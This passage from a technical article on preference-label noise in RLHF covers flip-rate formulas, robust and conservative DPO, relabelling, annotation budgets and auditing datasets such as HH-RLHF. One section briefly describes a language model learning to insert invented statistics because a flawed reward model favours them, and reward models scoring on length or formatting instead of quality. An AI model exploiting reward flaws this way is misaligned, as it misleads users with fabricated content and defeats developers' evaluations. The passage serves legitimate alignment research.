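The same formula applies to test sets. If a reward model picks the intended response with probability a, and test labels are flipped at random with probability ε, the model's measured accuracy is ε + (1 − 2ε)a. With 20% flips, a perfect model scores 80% and a model that is right 90% of the time scores 74%. A five-point improvement in true accuracy raises measured accuracy by three points.

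### Errors that favour one kind of response

Suppose 60% of annotators would prefer response A to response B on careful reading, but on 30% of labels the annotator picks B because it is longer. A's share falls to 0.7 × 0.6 = 42%, so B appears to be the preferred response. Only 18% of the labels are wrong, because 40% of the annotators who picked B for its length would have preferred it anyway. Flipping 30% of labels at random would make more labels wrong but leave A ahead with 54%.

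More data does not help, because it only narrows the reward model's estimate around the wrong order. The 95% interval for A's share runs from 39% to 45% with 1,000 labels and from 41.7% to 42.3% with 100,000. Randomising the order of the responses doesn't help either, since B is longer in both positions. Close pairs are the most vulnerable, since the habit has to affect only 17% of labels to reverse a 60% preference, but 44% to reverse a 90% preference.

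A test set labeled by the same annotators doesn't reveal the error, because a model that wrongly chooses B agrees with more of the labels on this pair (58%) than a model that correctly chooses A (42%). To find the error, a developer needs test pairs in which the longer response is known to be worse. Ghafouri and colleagues found that inconsistent annotators gave lower harm ratings, which would also be a systematic error if it reflects carelessness.

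### Experiments that flip labels on purpose

In *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024) flipped 30% of the labels in four public datasets and trained reward models with 350 million to 7 billion parameters. The models kept between 79% and 95% of their peak accuracy, and the researchers call the datasets extremely robust to noise. But guessing is already 50% accurate, so if peak accuracy were 70%, keeping 95% of it would mean a score of 66.5%, and keeping 79% would mean about 55%, little better than guessing. The 79% figure came from Llama 2 7B on HH-RLHF, where the chat version of the same model kept 93%.

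As the formula implies, the models' predicted probabilities moved towards 50%. This lowered their calibration error, the average gap between predicted probabilities and actual results, from 0.183 to 0.086 in one case. The lower error is not evidence of better data, because a model that gives every response 50% has a calibration error of zero. Shen and colleagues did not use the reward models to train language models.

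Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024), in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, measured how wrong labels affect the final model. They used DPO to train T5-Large, a small language model, on summaries of Reddit posts and on helpfulness dialogues from HH-RLHF. An 11-billion-parameter reward model supplied the correct labels, and the researchers introduced errors into 5% to 50% of them. They then used the same reward model to measure how often the trained model's responses beat those of the starting model.

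When the error rate was below 30%, raising it by ten percentage points lowered the win rate by less than ten points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered the win rate by 20 to 30 points. *ROPO* (2024) cites the 30-point figure without mentioning that it applies only to very noisy data. At an error rate of 45%, training still produced a win rate above 50%.

Gao and colleagues tested three kinds of error: labels flipped at a constant rate, labels flipped more often when the two responses are close in quality, and random noise added to the reward model's scores. All three did similar harm at the same error rate. However, under each kind the better response is still more likely to be labeled as preferred, so this result doesn't extend to systematic errors.

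Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences*, repeated the exercise with newer models. (This is not the team behind HelpSteer.) They flipped 20% or 40% of the labels in HH-RLHF's helpfulness data and in TL;DR, the Reddit summary dataset. To test a reward model, they had it choose the best of 20 responses. GPT-5 then compared that choice, or the response of a model trained with DPO, with the starting model's ordinary output. The table gives the win rates:

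| Model and method | HH-RLHF: no added flips | 20% | 40% | TL;DR: no added flips | 20% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, reward model | 80.0% | 78.3% | 69.7% | 79.4% | 76.4% | 69.1% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, DPO | 85.4% | 80.4% | 69.8% | 72.2% | 64.6% | 56.1% |
| Qwen-3-1.7B, reward model | 63.4% | 55.5% | 43.9% | 81.3% | 76.2% | 63.3% |
| Qwen-3-1.7B, DPO | 75.4% | 68.2% | 58.2% | 73.9% | 65.4% | 54.5% |

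In every row, going from 20% to 40% flipped labels does more damage than going from zero to 20%, and Gao and colleagues found the same pattern. The actual error rates are higher than the column headings because the original labels already contain mistakes. If 20% of the original labels were wrong, flipping 20% of all labels would bring the error rate to 32%, and flipping 40% would bring it to 44%. These rates are lower than the 40% and 60% that simple addition would give because some flips correct existing mistakes.

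### Why accuracy can hold up while the trained model gets worse

Accuracy depends only on which response scores higher, but RLHF also depends on the size of the gap. With the same starting model and penalty weight of 1 as in the earlier 70/30 example, a score gap of 2.2 makes the trained model give A 90% of the time. The shrunken gap of 1.05 lowers this to 74%, although the reward model's accuracy on the pair hasn't changed.

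A developer can partly compensate by reducing the penalty's weight. A weight of 0.48 restores the 90%, but a response that should appear 99% of the time then appears only 94% of the time, because flipped labels shrink large score gaps by a greater proportion than small ones. A smaller penalty also amplifies every other error in the scores.

A reward model's accuracy is also an average over a fixed set of test pairs, while the language model can learn to write whatever scores well. Suppose a reward model wrongly favours invented statistics, and only 5% of the test pairs contain any. Its accuracy falls by at most five points, yet the language model can learn to put an invented statistic in every response. Randomly flipped labels can create such faults when few training pairs involve a particular feature. If only three pairs do, and each label has a 30% chance of being flipped, at least two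 of the three labels will be wrong 22% of the time.

Win rate can also rise while accuracy falls. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) gives less weight to labels that are probably wrong. Its models, trained on UltraFeedback with 10%, 20% and 30% of the labels flipped, beat ordinary DPO trained on unflipped labels 53.4%, 53.7% and 55.1% of the time, as scored by a reward model on 2,000 prompts. Their accuracy on unflipped preference labels fell slightly. Flipping labels cannot have improved the data, so the win rate must partly reflect something other than how well the models learned the preferences.

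### Conservative and robust DPO

Several methods build the flip rate into the training loss. Let p be the probability that the model gives to the recorded choice. The ordinary DPO loss is −log p. Conservative DPO, which Mitchell proposed in 2023, uses label smoothing, meaning that it treats every label as slightly uncertain:

conservative loss = −(1 − ε) log p − ε log(1 − p)

At ε = 20%, this is a soft label of 80% on every pair. It keeps the model from being more than 80% sure of any label, which limits the harm if the model memorises a wrong one. But it does not undo the flips. If 74% of the labels favour A, the loss is lowest when the model gives A a probability of 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.74 = 64%, so the score gap shrinks a second time, from 1.05 to 0.59.

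Robust DPO, from Ray Chowdhury and colleagues, subtracts the reversed label's loss instead of adding it:

robust loss = [−(1 − ε) log p + ε log(1 − p)] / (1 − 2ε)

Suppose the model gives the intended choice a probability of 90%. The robust loss is −0.63 if the recorded label is correct and 3.04 if it is flipped. If 80% of the labels are correct, the average is 0.11, exactly the ordinary loss on a correct label. The effect of the flips therefore cancels out on average, and the model learns the true 90% preference for a response that 74% of the recorded labels favor.

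Another way to recover the 90% is to predict the labels as recorded, flips included:

loss = −log[(1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p)]

Ray Chowdhury and colleagues chose not to use this loss because its average on flipped labels differs from the ordinary loss on correct ones. But its minimum is still in the right place, and Wang and colleagues derive the same formula plus a constant.

The losses differ in how hard each label pushes the model to widen the score gap in favour of the recorded choice. For ε = 20%:

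| Loss | Model gives the recorded choice 90% | Model gives the recorded choice 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| Conservative DPO | −0.10 | 0.70 |
| Robust DPO | 0.43 | 1.23 |
| Predicting the recorded labels | 0.07 | 0.21 |

Once the model has learned the right order, a flipped label usually falls in the last column. There, robust DPO pushes hardest in the wrong direction and depends on correct labels from similar pairs to outweigh the mistake. Its push also never falls to zero, so a model that can memorise individual pairs keeps widening the gap on all of them, including the mislabelled ones. Training the model to predict the recorded labels gives almost no weight to a label that contradicts a confident model, which helps if the label is wrong but makes the model slow to correct its own mistakes.

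Ray Chowdhury and colleagues trained GPT-2 Large to write positive film reviews from 10,000 preference pairs, with 40% of the labels flipped. A sentiment classifier scored the reviews from 0 to 1. Ordinary DPO scored 0.88, and conservative DPO, which smooths the labels, scored 0.83. Robust DPO scored 0.99, the same as DPO trained on correct labels. When the researchers trained a reward model first, however, smoothing raised the score from 0.78 to 0.87, and the robust loss raised it to 0.94. The test was favourable because the flips were random, the researchers knew the flip rate, and they had already removed close pairs.

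Wang and colleagues also found little benefit from smoothing, the method used in conservative DPO. Averaged over both datasets and all three flip rates, Llama-3.2-3B's win rate was 71.4% with ordinary DPO, 70.7% with conservative DPO, 84.7% with robust DPO and 85.9% with their own loss. Even with no added flips, however, robust DPO raised the win rate on TL;DR from 72.2% to 85.9%, far more than adding 20% flips lowered it. Correcting wrong labels may therefore explain only part of the gain.

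Results on safety data are less encouraging. *CompassDPO* (2026) flipped up to 30% of the labels in PKU-SafeRLHF and found that with conservative and robust DPO, performance declined more slowly but still fell noticeably at the higher flip rates. Each paper that proposes a new method reports that the method matches or beats the alternatives, so the rankings need independent confirmation.

### When the flip rate is wrong or varies

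These corrections assume a single, known flip rate below 50%, but in practice developers have to estimate it. On HH-RLHF, Ray Chowdhury and colleagues tried rates from 10% to 40% and chose 10% because it gave robust DPO the best accuracy on held-out labels. Held-out labels can guide this choice if their errors are random, but not if they share a systematic error with the training data.

Overestimating the flip rate is risky. Suppose 90% of careful annotators prefer A, the real flip rate is 5% and the developer assumes 20%. A gets 86% of the labels, and the correction estimates the preference for A at (0.86 − 0.2) / 0.6 = 110%. No model can predict a probability above 100%, so the robust loss keeps falling as the score gap widens.

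Wang and colleagues prove that their loss still finds the best solution if the assumed rate of wrong labels is too high, so they recommend a high estimate. However, they assume that all careful annotators prefer the same response. Where tastes differ, an assumed rate of 40% pushes the model towards certainty in favour of any response with more than 60% of the labels, even if none of the labels is a mistake.

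For the same reason, a developer should not use the disagreement rate as the flip rate. In the earlier example of 73% agreement, about 16% of labels went against the more popular response, but only about 5% were slips.

An accurate average flip rate can also produce wrong corrections when the rate varies between items. Suppose the true preference for A is 90% on every pair, the flip rate is 5% on easy pairs and 35% on technical ones, and the developer uses 20% for all of them. On the easy pairs, the correction gives an impossible 110%. On the technical pairs, A gets 62% of the labels, and the correction raises this only to 70%.

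*When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) tested preference labels flipped with a probability that depended on features such as length. Ordinary DPO deteriorated quickly, while the conservative and robust versions held up moderately well. The paper's own method, which learns a separate flip probability for each pair, did best. This approach works when the flips follow a pattern the method can represent, as they did in this simulation. With real labels, the method would also have to distinguish annotators who lazily pick the longer response from those who sincerely prefer it, which it can't do from the labels alone.

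Flip rates also vary between annotators. *RE-PO* criticises standard methods for treating all labels as equally reliable despite differences in expertise and effort. Someone who guesses on half the pairs has a flip rate of 25%, while a careful colleague may have a rate of 2%. A developer who has kept annotators' IDs can estimate each person's rate from repeated pairs and test pairs, then use it in the loss for that person's labels.

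Systematic error needs a different remedy, because no single ε describes it. *Robust Preference Optimization* (2024) trains the language model to match a reward model's scores and penalizes it for moving too far from a reference. It reports results similar to DPO's on unbiased data and significantly better ones on biased data. The penalty limits how far the model follows a bias, but it can't reveal which response annotators would have preferred if they had read carefully.

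### Filtering and relabelling with reward models

Instead of changing the loss, a developer can look for the wrong labels. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues mention an earlier paper, *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, whose remedies include flipping some labels. A committee of reward models can select the candidates:

1. Divide the pairs into several parts. For each part, train a few reward models on the others, so that no model scores a pair it learned from.
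2. For each pair, average the models' score gaps in favour of the recorded choice and note how much the models differ.
3. Flag the pairs where the models agree that the other response is clearly better.
4. Drop the flagged pairs, reverse their labels or send them back to annotators.

Reversing a label is justified only if the label is more likely to be a mistake than a sincere minority choice. Suppose 90% of careful annotators prefer A, the flip rate is 20% and the label is B. The probability that the annotator preferred A and the label was flipped is 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18, and the probability that the annotator preferred B and the label was not flipped is 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08, so the label has a 69% chance of being a mistake. At a flip rate of 5%, that chance falls to 32%, and reversing the label would usually make it wrong.

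In general, reversing a label helps only when the true preference for the other response exceeds 1 − ε. Because the committee learned from flipped labels, its probabilities are too close to 50%, and the developer has to correct them with the flip formula before applying this threshold.

Even justified reversals distort the data. In the 20% example, reversing every label for B turns a true split of 90 to 10 into 100 to 0. Systematic errors increase the distortion, because a committee trained on labels from annotators who favour long responses will flag careful labels that prefer short responses as errors.

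Gao and colleagues tested a simpler filter that removed pairs whose two responses had close scores, regardless of which one the label favoured. The filter helped against errors concentrated on close pairs, even at a threshold that removed more than half the data, but it did nothing against constant-rate flips, which are as common on clear pairs as on close ones. The scores came from the same reward model that had supplied the correct labels, and no developer has such a model in practice.

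Finding the wrong labels remains difficult. In *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, only 26–51% of the reduction in weight fell on flipped pairs, and the rest fell on correct ones. Another method, PLC-DPO, spread its reduction evenly over flipped and correct pairs and had almost the same average win rate (54.0% versus 54.1%). Both methods may help mainly by making training more cautious.

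*Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) gives another reason to suspect this, because it reports better results than ordinary DPO at a flip level of 0.6. If that means 60% of the labels were reversed, most of them favoured the worse response, and no method could have learned the right order from them.

Before reversing labels, a developer should have careful annotators judge about 100 of the flagged pairs without seeing the recorded label or the committee's choice. If the annotators agree with the recorded label on more than half, reversing the flagged labels would add more errors than it removes.

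## Choosing between more labels and better labels

Suppose a developer can afford 3,000 labels from annotators who are each right 70% of the time. Labelling 3,000 pairs once gives labels that are 70% accurate. Labelling 1,000 pairs three times and taking the majority vote gives an accuracy of

0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 78.4%

Ray Chowdhury and colleagues' bounds for flipped labels imply that n pairs with a flip rate of ε are worth about (1 − 2ε)² × n pairs with perfect labels. By this rough measure, the 3,000 single labels are worth 3,000 × 0.4² = 480 perfect ones, and the 1,000 majority labels are worth 1,000 × 0.568² = 323. If pairs cost nothing to prepare, single labels are better value.

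### When another label is worth more than a new pair

Pairs do cost something, because the developer has to find prompts, filter them and generate responses. The more this costs, the stronger the case for getting several labels from each pair. With the same formula, one label per pair and a majority of three are equally good value at these preparation costs:

| Accuracy of one annotator | Accuracy of a majority of three | Preparation cost per pair at which the options tie |
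|---|---|---|
| 60% | 64.8% | 0.7 labels |
| 70% | 78.4% | 1.0 label |
| 80% | 89.6% | 1.7 labels |
| 90% | 97.2% | 4.1 labels |

Generating two responses to an existing prompt usually costs much less than a human label, which favours labelling each pair once. If specialists write the prompts, preparing a pair may cost more than labelling it, and repeated labels become the better choice.

Developers can also improve labels by hiring better annotators. If pairs are free and a specialist's label costs three times as much, specialists have to be right about 85% of the time for 1,000 of their labels to match the 3,000 cheap ones. At 90%, the 1,000 specialist labels are worth 640 perfect ones, twice what the majority votes are worth.

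Sheng, Provost and Ipeirotis (2008), in *Get Another Label?*, tested repeated labelling on 12 classification datasets. They reversed correct labels at random to simulate annotator errors, then trained decision trees. When the simulated annotators were 60% accurate and preparing an item cost three times as much as one label, the majority vote of five labels per item beat single labels on 11 datasets and tied on the other.

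When items were free, the result depended on how much the model could still learn from new ones. On a mushroom dataset with 60% accuracy, adding labels to 100 existing items worked better than labelling new items. The formula predicts the opposite, probably because it is based on errors averaging out across items, while a decision tree can memorise individual mistakes. With 80% accuracy and only 50 items, labelling new items worked better, since a model can learn only a limited amount from 50 items, even with perfect labels.

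Developers don't have to give every item the same number of labels. Sheng and colleagues found that buying more labels for the items with the most evenly split votes eventually did worse than treating all items equally. If annotators are right 60% of the time, a vote of 600 to 400 leaves almost no doubt about the answer, but developers following this rule would keep buying labels for that item because the vote is still fairly close. They would never revisit an item on which the first three annotators all made the same mistake, because that vote was unanimous.

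A better rule estimates the probability that the majority is wrong. If all levels of support are equally likely beforehand, this probability is about 31% after a 2-to-1 vote and 6% after a 3-to-0 vote. Combining this estimate with the trained model's uncertainty gave an average accuracy of 79.5%, compared with 73.7% when the labels were spread evenly.

These experiments assumed that annotators were equally accurate and made independent mistakes, so the results may not hold for preference pairs on which annotators make the same mistake or differ in taste.

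### Evidence for small, careful datasets

LIMA (2023) popularized the case for small datasets by tuning a 65-billion-parameter model into a capable assistant with only 1,000 carefully chosen prompts and responses. But the model learned by imitating these examples, so LIMA's success is weak evidence of how many preference labels a reward model needs.

HelpSteer2 is more relevant. Wang and colleagues trained the same Llama 3 70B base model on its roughly 10,000 pairs, which remained after heavy filtering, and on HH-RLHF, which is more than ten times as large. RewardBench's overall score is the average of four categories:

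| Training data | Overall | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2 | 88.8% | 91.3% | 80.3% | 92.8% | 90.7% |
| HH-RLHF | 73.9% | 94.4% | 54.6% | 81.2% | 65.6% |

The model trained on HelpSteer2, the smaller dataset, scored 15 points higher overall than the one trained on HH-RLHF but lower on ordinary chat. Label quality is only one possible reason for the gap. HelpSteer2's responses came mostly from newer and stronger models, and its prompts covered different subjects. The researchers also trained for two passes over HelpSteer2 but only one over HH-RLHF, and they used the learning rate they had chosen for HelpSteer2 on both.

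The training objectives also differed. The HelpSteer2 model learned to predict five separate scores for each response, and Wang and colleagues credit this with part of its success. HH-RLHF records only choices, so it cannot supply those scores. But the objective is not the whole explanation, because the original HelpSteer dataset has the same five scores and a model trained on it reached only 66.1%. HelpSteer had one annotator per response, while HelpSteer2 had at least three, but the two datasets' prompts and responses also differed.

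Shen and colleagues also found that a reward model trained on 10,000 examples from PKU-SafeRLHF could score higher on RewardBench than one trained on 140,000 from HH-RLHF, although HH-RLHF did best on the benchmark's reasoning questions. This suggests that a dataset's relevance to the test can matter more than its size.

HelpSteer2 did less well in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, where Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained reward models on nearly 40 public datasets and averaged each model's scores across seven benchmarks. HelpSteer2 scored 63.6 and finished in the lower half, while the best dataset scored 69.4. These models learned only which response won, so they could not benefit from HelpSteer2's detailed scores. More data did not guarantee a better result either, since combining all the datasets gave 68.9, slightly less than the best one alone.

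### Human checks on millions of pairs

Liu and colleagues then tried to get both quality and quantity. They collected 40 million public preference pairs, nearly all containing text written by language models, and kept 26 million:

1. Language models described pairs by type of task, how objective and controversial the choice was, and what a good response needed.
2. Fewer than 20 trained annotators checked a small share of the pairs, producing what the researchers call gold labels. Annotators could use search engines and language models but had to make the final decision. They discarded pairs they couldn't decide.
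3. The researchers trained a reward model on pairs labelled by language models and tested it on the gold labels. They looked for new pairs similar to those it got wrong, and had language models label them with similar gold pairs as examples. Eight rounds of this produced about a million pairs.
4. No annotators took part in the last stage, which covered the remaining pairs. The researchers kept a pair if its original label agreed with a reward model trained only on gold labels, and with either the best reward model from the third step or the language models.

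The best reward model trained on the 26 million pairs averaged 85.8 on the seven benchmarks with 8 billion parameters, while the best earlier open model averaged 73.8 with 70 billion. Adding rejected pairs with their labels reversed raised the score to 88.6. People agreed with 92% of a sample of the reversals, so the original labels on many of these pairs were probably wrong. But the last stage contained no pairs that people had originally labelled, so this is not evidence about the error rate of human labels.

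The researchers' smaller experiments help separate the effects of size and quality. In an early version of the project, adding 12 million unchecked pairs barely improved results, while about 290,000 checked pairs were enough to beat the earlier 70-billion-parameter model. After eight rounds, human-guided checking with reversed labels scored 83.0, compared with 74.5 for a fully automatic version and 72.2 for unchecked data.

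How the annotators worked mattered as well. The starting reward model scored 71.0. Labels from annotators who saw only the conversation and the two responses raised this to 71.4, which could be chance, since the batches of pairs already differed by up to 0.6 points. Adding the descriptions from the first step raised the score to 72.1, and allowing search engines and language models raised it to 74.2.

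A separate comparison had people and language models label the gold pairs again:

| Method | Agreement with gold labels, objective pairs | Agreement with gold labels, subjective pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Language models alone | 75% | 63% |
| People without language models | 81% | 76% |
| Language models with human curation | 87% | 77% |
| The same, with similar gold pairs as examples | 93% | 84% |

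The 87% and 81% figures measure agreement with earlier labels, not accuracy. The annotators who made those labels could use language models, so the comparison is biased towards methods that also use them. On subjective pairs, the advantage shrinks to one point. The results support giving annotators tools for checking facts and code, but are weak evidence that a language model improves judgements of taste, where its suggestions may replace the annotator's own view.

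Human annotation was a small part of the project. The team produced 2,000 to 3,000 annotations a week for about nine months, or roughly 80,000 to 120,000 in total, at an estimated cost of $0.10 to $0.70 each. Some of the researchers annotated without pay, so another developer would probably pay more. The paper's sample budget of $50,000 is also too optimistic, because it allocates half for 50,000 human labels and the other half for 500,000 labels from language models, leaving nothing for the several million automatically checked pairs it also includes.

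### Whether to drop contested pairs

Dropping pairs on which annotators disagree is a common way to make a dataset look better, but it can remove useful examples. Gooding and Mansoor (2023) tested this in *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, using OpenAI's comparisons of summaries. They trained 13-billion-parameter reward models on four sets of 2,000 pairs, one with the highest agreement, one with the lowest, one with a range of agreement levels and one chosen at random.

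The model trained on pairs with a range of agreement levels was the most accurate on new pairs. The one trained on the lowest-agreement pairs was clearly the worst, which is unsurprising because some of those pairs had votes as close as 11 to 11, where the recorded winner is arbitrary. High-agreement pairs have the opposite weakness, because one summary is often so much better that a model can recognise it from superficial features.

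The model trained on the mixed set was better at judging whether a summary selected the important content. Its scores had a correlation of 0.74 with experts' ratings, compared with 0.51 for the high-agreement model. The high-agreement model was better at judging factual consistency, with a correlation of 0.75 against 0.35. Because the random set closely resembled the mixed set and performed almost as well, the practical lesson is to avoid selecting pairs for high agreement rather than to engineer a particular mixture.

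This was a single study of summaries, and other evidence is indirect. Shen and colleagues found that pairs of clearly different responses often helped a reward model with 350 million parameters more than random pairs did, but made little difference to models with a billion or more. Liu and colleagues discarded undecidable pairs and got good results, but did not test keeping them.

Dropping a contested pair also saves no money once the developer has paid for its labels. A developer who trains on individual annotators' votes can keep the pair even if the vote was evenly split. When training on majority labels, it makes sense to leave out near-even splits but keep pairs with a modest majority.

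### Running a pilot

The formula gives only a first guess, because it ignores shared mistakes and the diminishing value of new pairs. A developer planning a large dataset can test the choice directly:

1. **Label about 400 random pairs five times each.** Record the cost of preparing a pair and of obtaining a label, including quality checks.
2. **Estimate the annotators' accuracy.** If all disagreement is random error, 58% agreement between two annotators means that each is right about 70% of the time. Check this against pairs with known answers, since differences in taste lower agreement and shared mistakes raise it.
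3. **Build a separate test set of about 1,000 pairs,** with several labels each from the most careful annotators available. If two reward models give different answers on 10% of these pairs, the difference in their accuracy has a standard error of about one point, so gains below two points could easily be chance.
4. **Label another 4,000 pairs once each.** Train reward models on 500, 1,000, 2,000 and 4,000 of them, with the same starting model and settings, and repeat each size with different random selections. This shows how much new pairs still help.
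5. **Add two labels to each of 1,000 pairs.** Train on the majority votes and on the separate votes, then compare both with a model trained on the original 1,000 labels plus as many new pairs as the extra labels would have bought.
6. **Divide each gain by its cost.** Suppose a label costs $0.60 and preparing a pair costs $0.30. The 2,000 extra labels cost $1,200, which would also buy 1,333 new pairs with one label each. If the new pairs raise accuracy from 66% to 70.2% and the extra labels raise it to 67.8%, the gains are 3.5 and 1.5 points per $1,000, and new pairs are the better purchase.

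The test set in the third step may need many more labels per pair if it covers matters of taste. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) reports that, for a fixed total number of ratings, comparisons between models can be more reproducible with fewer items and up to 100 ratings per item. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) finds that the best number of ratings per item is higher still when the analysis accounts for annotators' habits across items. In one analysis of DICES, it rose from 40 to 100. This many labels are unnecessary for a factual error that someone has confirmed.

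The whole pilot takes about 11,000 labels, which is too many for a project that can afford only 3,000. A project of that size should stop after the second step and use the break-even table. A larger one should repeat the comparison as the dataset grows, because new pairs usually become less valuable. Shen and colleagues recommend reporting how much the full dataset improves on 10–25% of it. If the gain is very small, additional spending should go to better labels or different prompts.

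## Auditing and documenting a preference dataset

A dataset's size and published agreement figure do not show whether the labels are good. Developers therefore need to audit both the data they buy and the public datasets they reuse. They should check for duplicates first, because duplicates distort every later calculation.

### Duplicates and leaked test questions

A script can count exact duplicates after removing differences in spacing and capitalization. To find near-duplicates, it can compare shared word sequences or embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. Any overlap between training and test data is a warning that the test score may be inflated. Suppose a reward model is right on 70% of new pairs and 98% of pairs it was trained on. If 10% of the test pairs also appear in the training data, its score rises to 72.8% without any improvement in the model.

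Different pairs can also come from the same conversation. *Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025) notes that HH-RLHF contains about 160,000 comparisons of dialogue snapshots, so two pairs may come from successive turns of one chat. The developer should keep all pairs from a conversation together in either the training set or the test set.

Preference datasets can also contain prompts from public benchmarks. Wang and colleagues list TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions, among the prompt sources of a group of datasets that includes UltraFeedback. TruthfulQA is not a fair test for a model tuned on its questions. HelpSteer3-Preference needs to be checked for overlap with WildBench, since both drew prompts from WildChat.

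The two responses in a pair may also be nearly identical. Shen and colleagues measured this with cosine similarity, which is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction, and found many more similar pairs in HH-RLHF than in UltraFeedback. HH-RLHF's responses came from a single family of models, which probably explains part of the difference. Meta removed pairs with similar responses before training Llama 3's reward model.

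Deleting every pair of similar responses, however, would remove useful examples. RM-Bench contains pairs that differ by a single wrong word, and a reward model needs to detect such errors. A developer can safely drop pairs with identical responses, but should check a sample of the near-identical pairs before deleting any.

### Relabelling a random sample

The next step is to have at least two careful annotators independently judge each of about 400 randomly chosen pairs without seeing the recorded labels. It is a warning sign if they agree with the recorded labels much less often than with each other.

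If all disagreement comes from independent mistakes, the developer can estimate the share of wrong labels:

e = (1 − A − r) / (1 − 2r)

Here A is the relabellers' agreement with the recorded labels, and r is the relabellers' own error rate. Suppose two relabellers agree with each other on 85% of pairs, which implies that each is wrong on about 8%. If they agree with the recorded labels on 78%, about 17% of those labels are wrong. With 400 pairs, sampling error alone could move this estimate by about five points either way. Differences in taste also inflate the estimate, so the developer should read the contested pairs before calling the labels wrong.

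In HH-RLHF, annotators agreed with Anthropic's researchers 63% of the time. This implies that about 37% of the labels are wrong if the researchers made no mistakes, or about 25% if both groups were equally accurate. Both estimates are probably too high, because they count differences of taste as errors and the sample may have been unusually poor.

*Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) uses ten reward models to measure how well each HH-RLHF label fits the rest of the data. Training on the worst-fitting fifth of pairs made a reward model less accurate on held-out labels, and training on the next fifth left its accuracy at about chance. These results suggest that about 20% of the labels are wrong and another 20% are ambiguous. But the method is partly circular, because a sincere minority preference also fits the rest of the data badly and the held-out labels came from the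 same annotators.

The label-flipping experiments by Shen and colleagues give weaker evidence of noise. As labels were flipped, reward models trained on HH-RLHF and on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two anonymous models, lost confidence faster than those trained on other datasets. The researchers suggest that HH-RLHF may have had more wrong labels to begin with. Its many similar response pairs could also explain the result, since a model is likely to be less confident when two responses are close.

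Chatbot Arena's operators, Chiang and colleagues (2024), had experts re-judge some of the comparisons its users had voted on. The experts agreed with users on about 73–83% of comparisons and with each other on about 79–90%. By this test, the votes are reasonably good but less reliable than expert labels. Each comparison paired a stronger model with a weaker one, so agreement may be lower when the models are similar in quality.

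Datasets that include written reasons for their scores take less work to check. In UltraFeedback, GPT-4 gave each response an overall score and a written critique. In 2023 Argilla, a company that makes annotation software, noticed that some responses with strongly negative critiques had scores of 10 out of 10. A later release of UltraFeedback corrected the scores, but anyone who trained on the original ones treated some of the worst responses as the best. A developer can find such errors by having a language model predict each score from its critique, then reading the cases where the predicted and original scores differ most.

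### Shortcuts that predict the winner

A reward model may learn to recognise winners by length or formatting instead of quality. To test for this, the developer can train a simple model that receives only the difference in length, the number of headings, list items and bold phrases, and the order of the responses. If the simple model picks the recorded winner on 64% of new pairs and the full reward model does so on only 68%, the reward model may have learned little beyond style.

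Long responses are sometimes better, so the developer also needs pairs in which style and quality point in opposite directions. RM-Bench supplies these by lengthening and formatting the wrong response. Wang and colleagues used it to compare two reward models, one trained on HelpSteer3-Preference's English-language subsets and the other on its Multilingual subset. The table shows how often each preferred a short correct response:

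| Wrong response | English reward model | Multilingual reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 84.6% | 84.7% |
| Long | 59.8% | 78.3% |
| Long, with Markdown formatting | 54.9% | 76.7% |

The two reward models are equally accurate when both responses are short, but the English one's accuracy is close to chance when the wrong response is long and formatted. The annotators of its training data may have favoured long responses, or long responses may have been better more often in the English subsets. The language model trained with the English reward model still scored higher on Arena Hard. That benchmark uses a language model as its judge, which may also favour long answers, so a high score does not rule out that the reward model relies on length.

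In 2024, Chatbot Arena's operators also checked whether the style of responses affected users' votes. Length had by far the largest effect of the style features they examined, and the ranking of models changed when they controlled for style.

Test sets can have shortcuts too. Wang and colleagues, citing earlier work, point out that the chosen responses to RewardBench's maths questions put the answer in a LaTeX box (`\boxed{}`), while the rejected ones put it after the heading "# Answer". A reward model could therefore choose correctly without checking the maths. GPT-4 also determined the right answer to some of the difficult chat prompts, which favours reward models trained on GPT-4's labels. The best models score above 95%, so RewardBench can barely distinguish between them.

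Wang and colleagues also criticise HH-RLHF and OpenAssistant for weak quality control and UltraFeedback for relying on GPT-4's judgement. They were releasing a competing dataset, whose quality they rated as good, while they rated UltraFeedback's as moderate and the other two as poor. Their main evidence against UltraFeedback is that GPT-4 scored only 86.0% on RewardBench, which they call biased. The bias should have helped GPT-4, so the criticism may still be right, but it needs support from a better test. Shen and colleagues compared existing datasets and did not present one of their own. Argilla published its own cleaned version of UltraFeedback, but anyone can verify the mismatch it found.

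### Safety labels that contradict each other

For safety data, the developer should collect pairs in which one response refuses a dangerous request and the other complies, then calculate how often annotators preferred the refusal for each type of request. A rate close to 0% or 100% suggests that annotators followed one policy. A rate near 50% means that they followed different policies, or that the category mixes requests that deserve different treatment.

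The developer should repeat the calculation for each part of the dataset. In HH-RLHF, annotators can reject a refusal in the helpfulness part and prefer the same refusal in the harmlessness part. Both labels may be correct because annotators answered a different question in each part. Chehbouni and colleagues audited HH-RLHF in *Beyond the Safety Bundle* (2024) and concluded that poorly defined concepts and low-quality data can lead to models whose safety behaviour differs between demographic groups.

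The check is easier if annotators record safety separately from preference. For Llama 2, Meta's annotators stated whether one, both or neither of the responses was safe. A script can then search data collected to improve safety for contradictory pairs, in which the annotator preferred an unsafe response to a safe one.

A high safety score on a benchmark doesn't replace this check. NVIDIA filtered unsafe content out of HelpSteer3-Preference, yet reward models trained on its subsets score about 88% to 95% on RM-Bench's safety questions. Much of that ability probably comes from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, the tuned model they started from.

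### Where prompts, responses and labels came from

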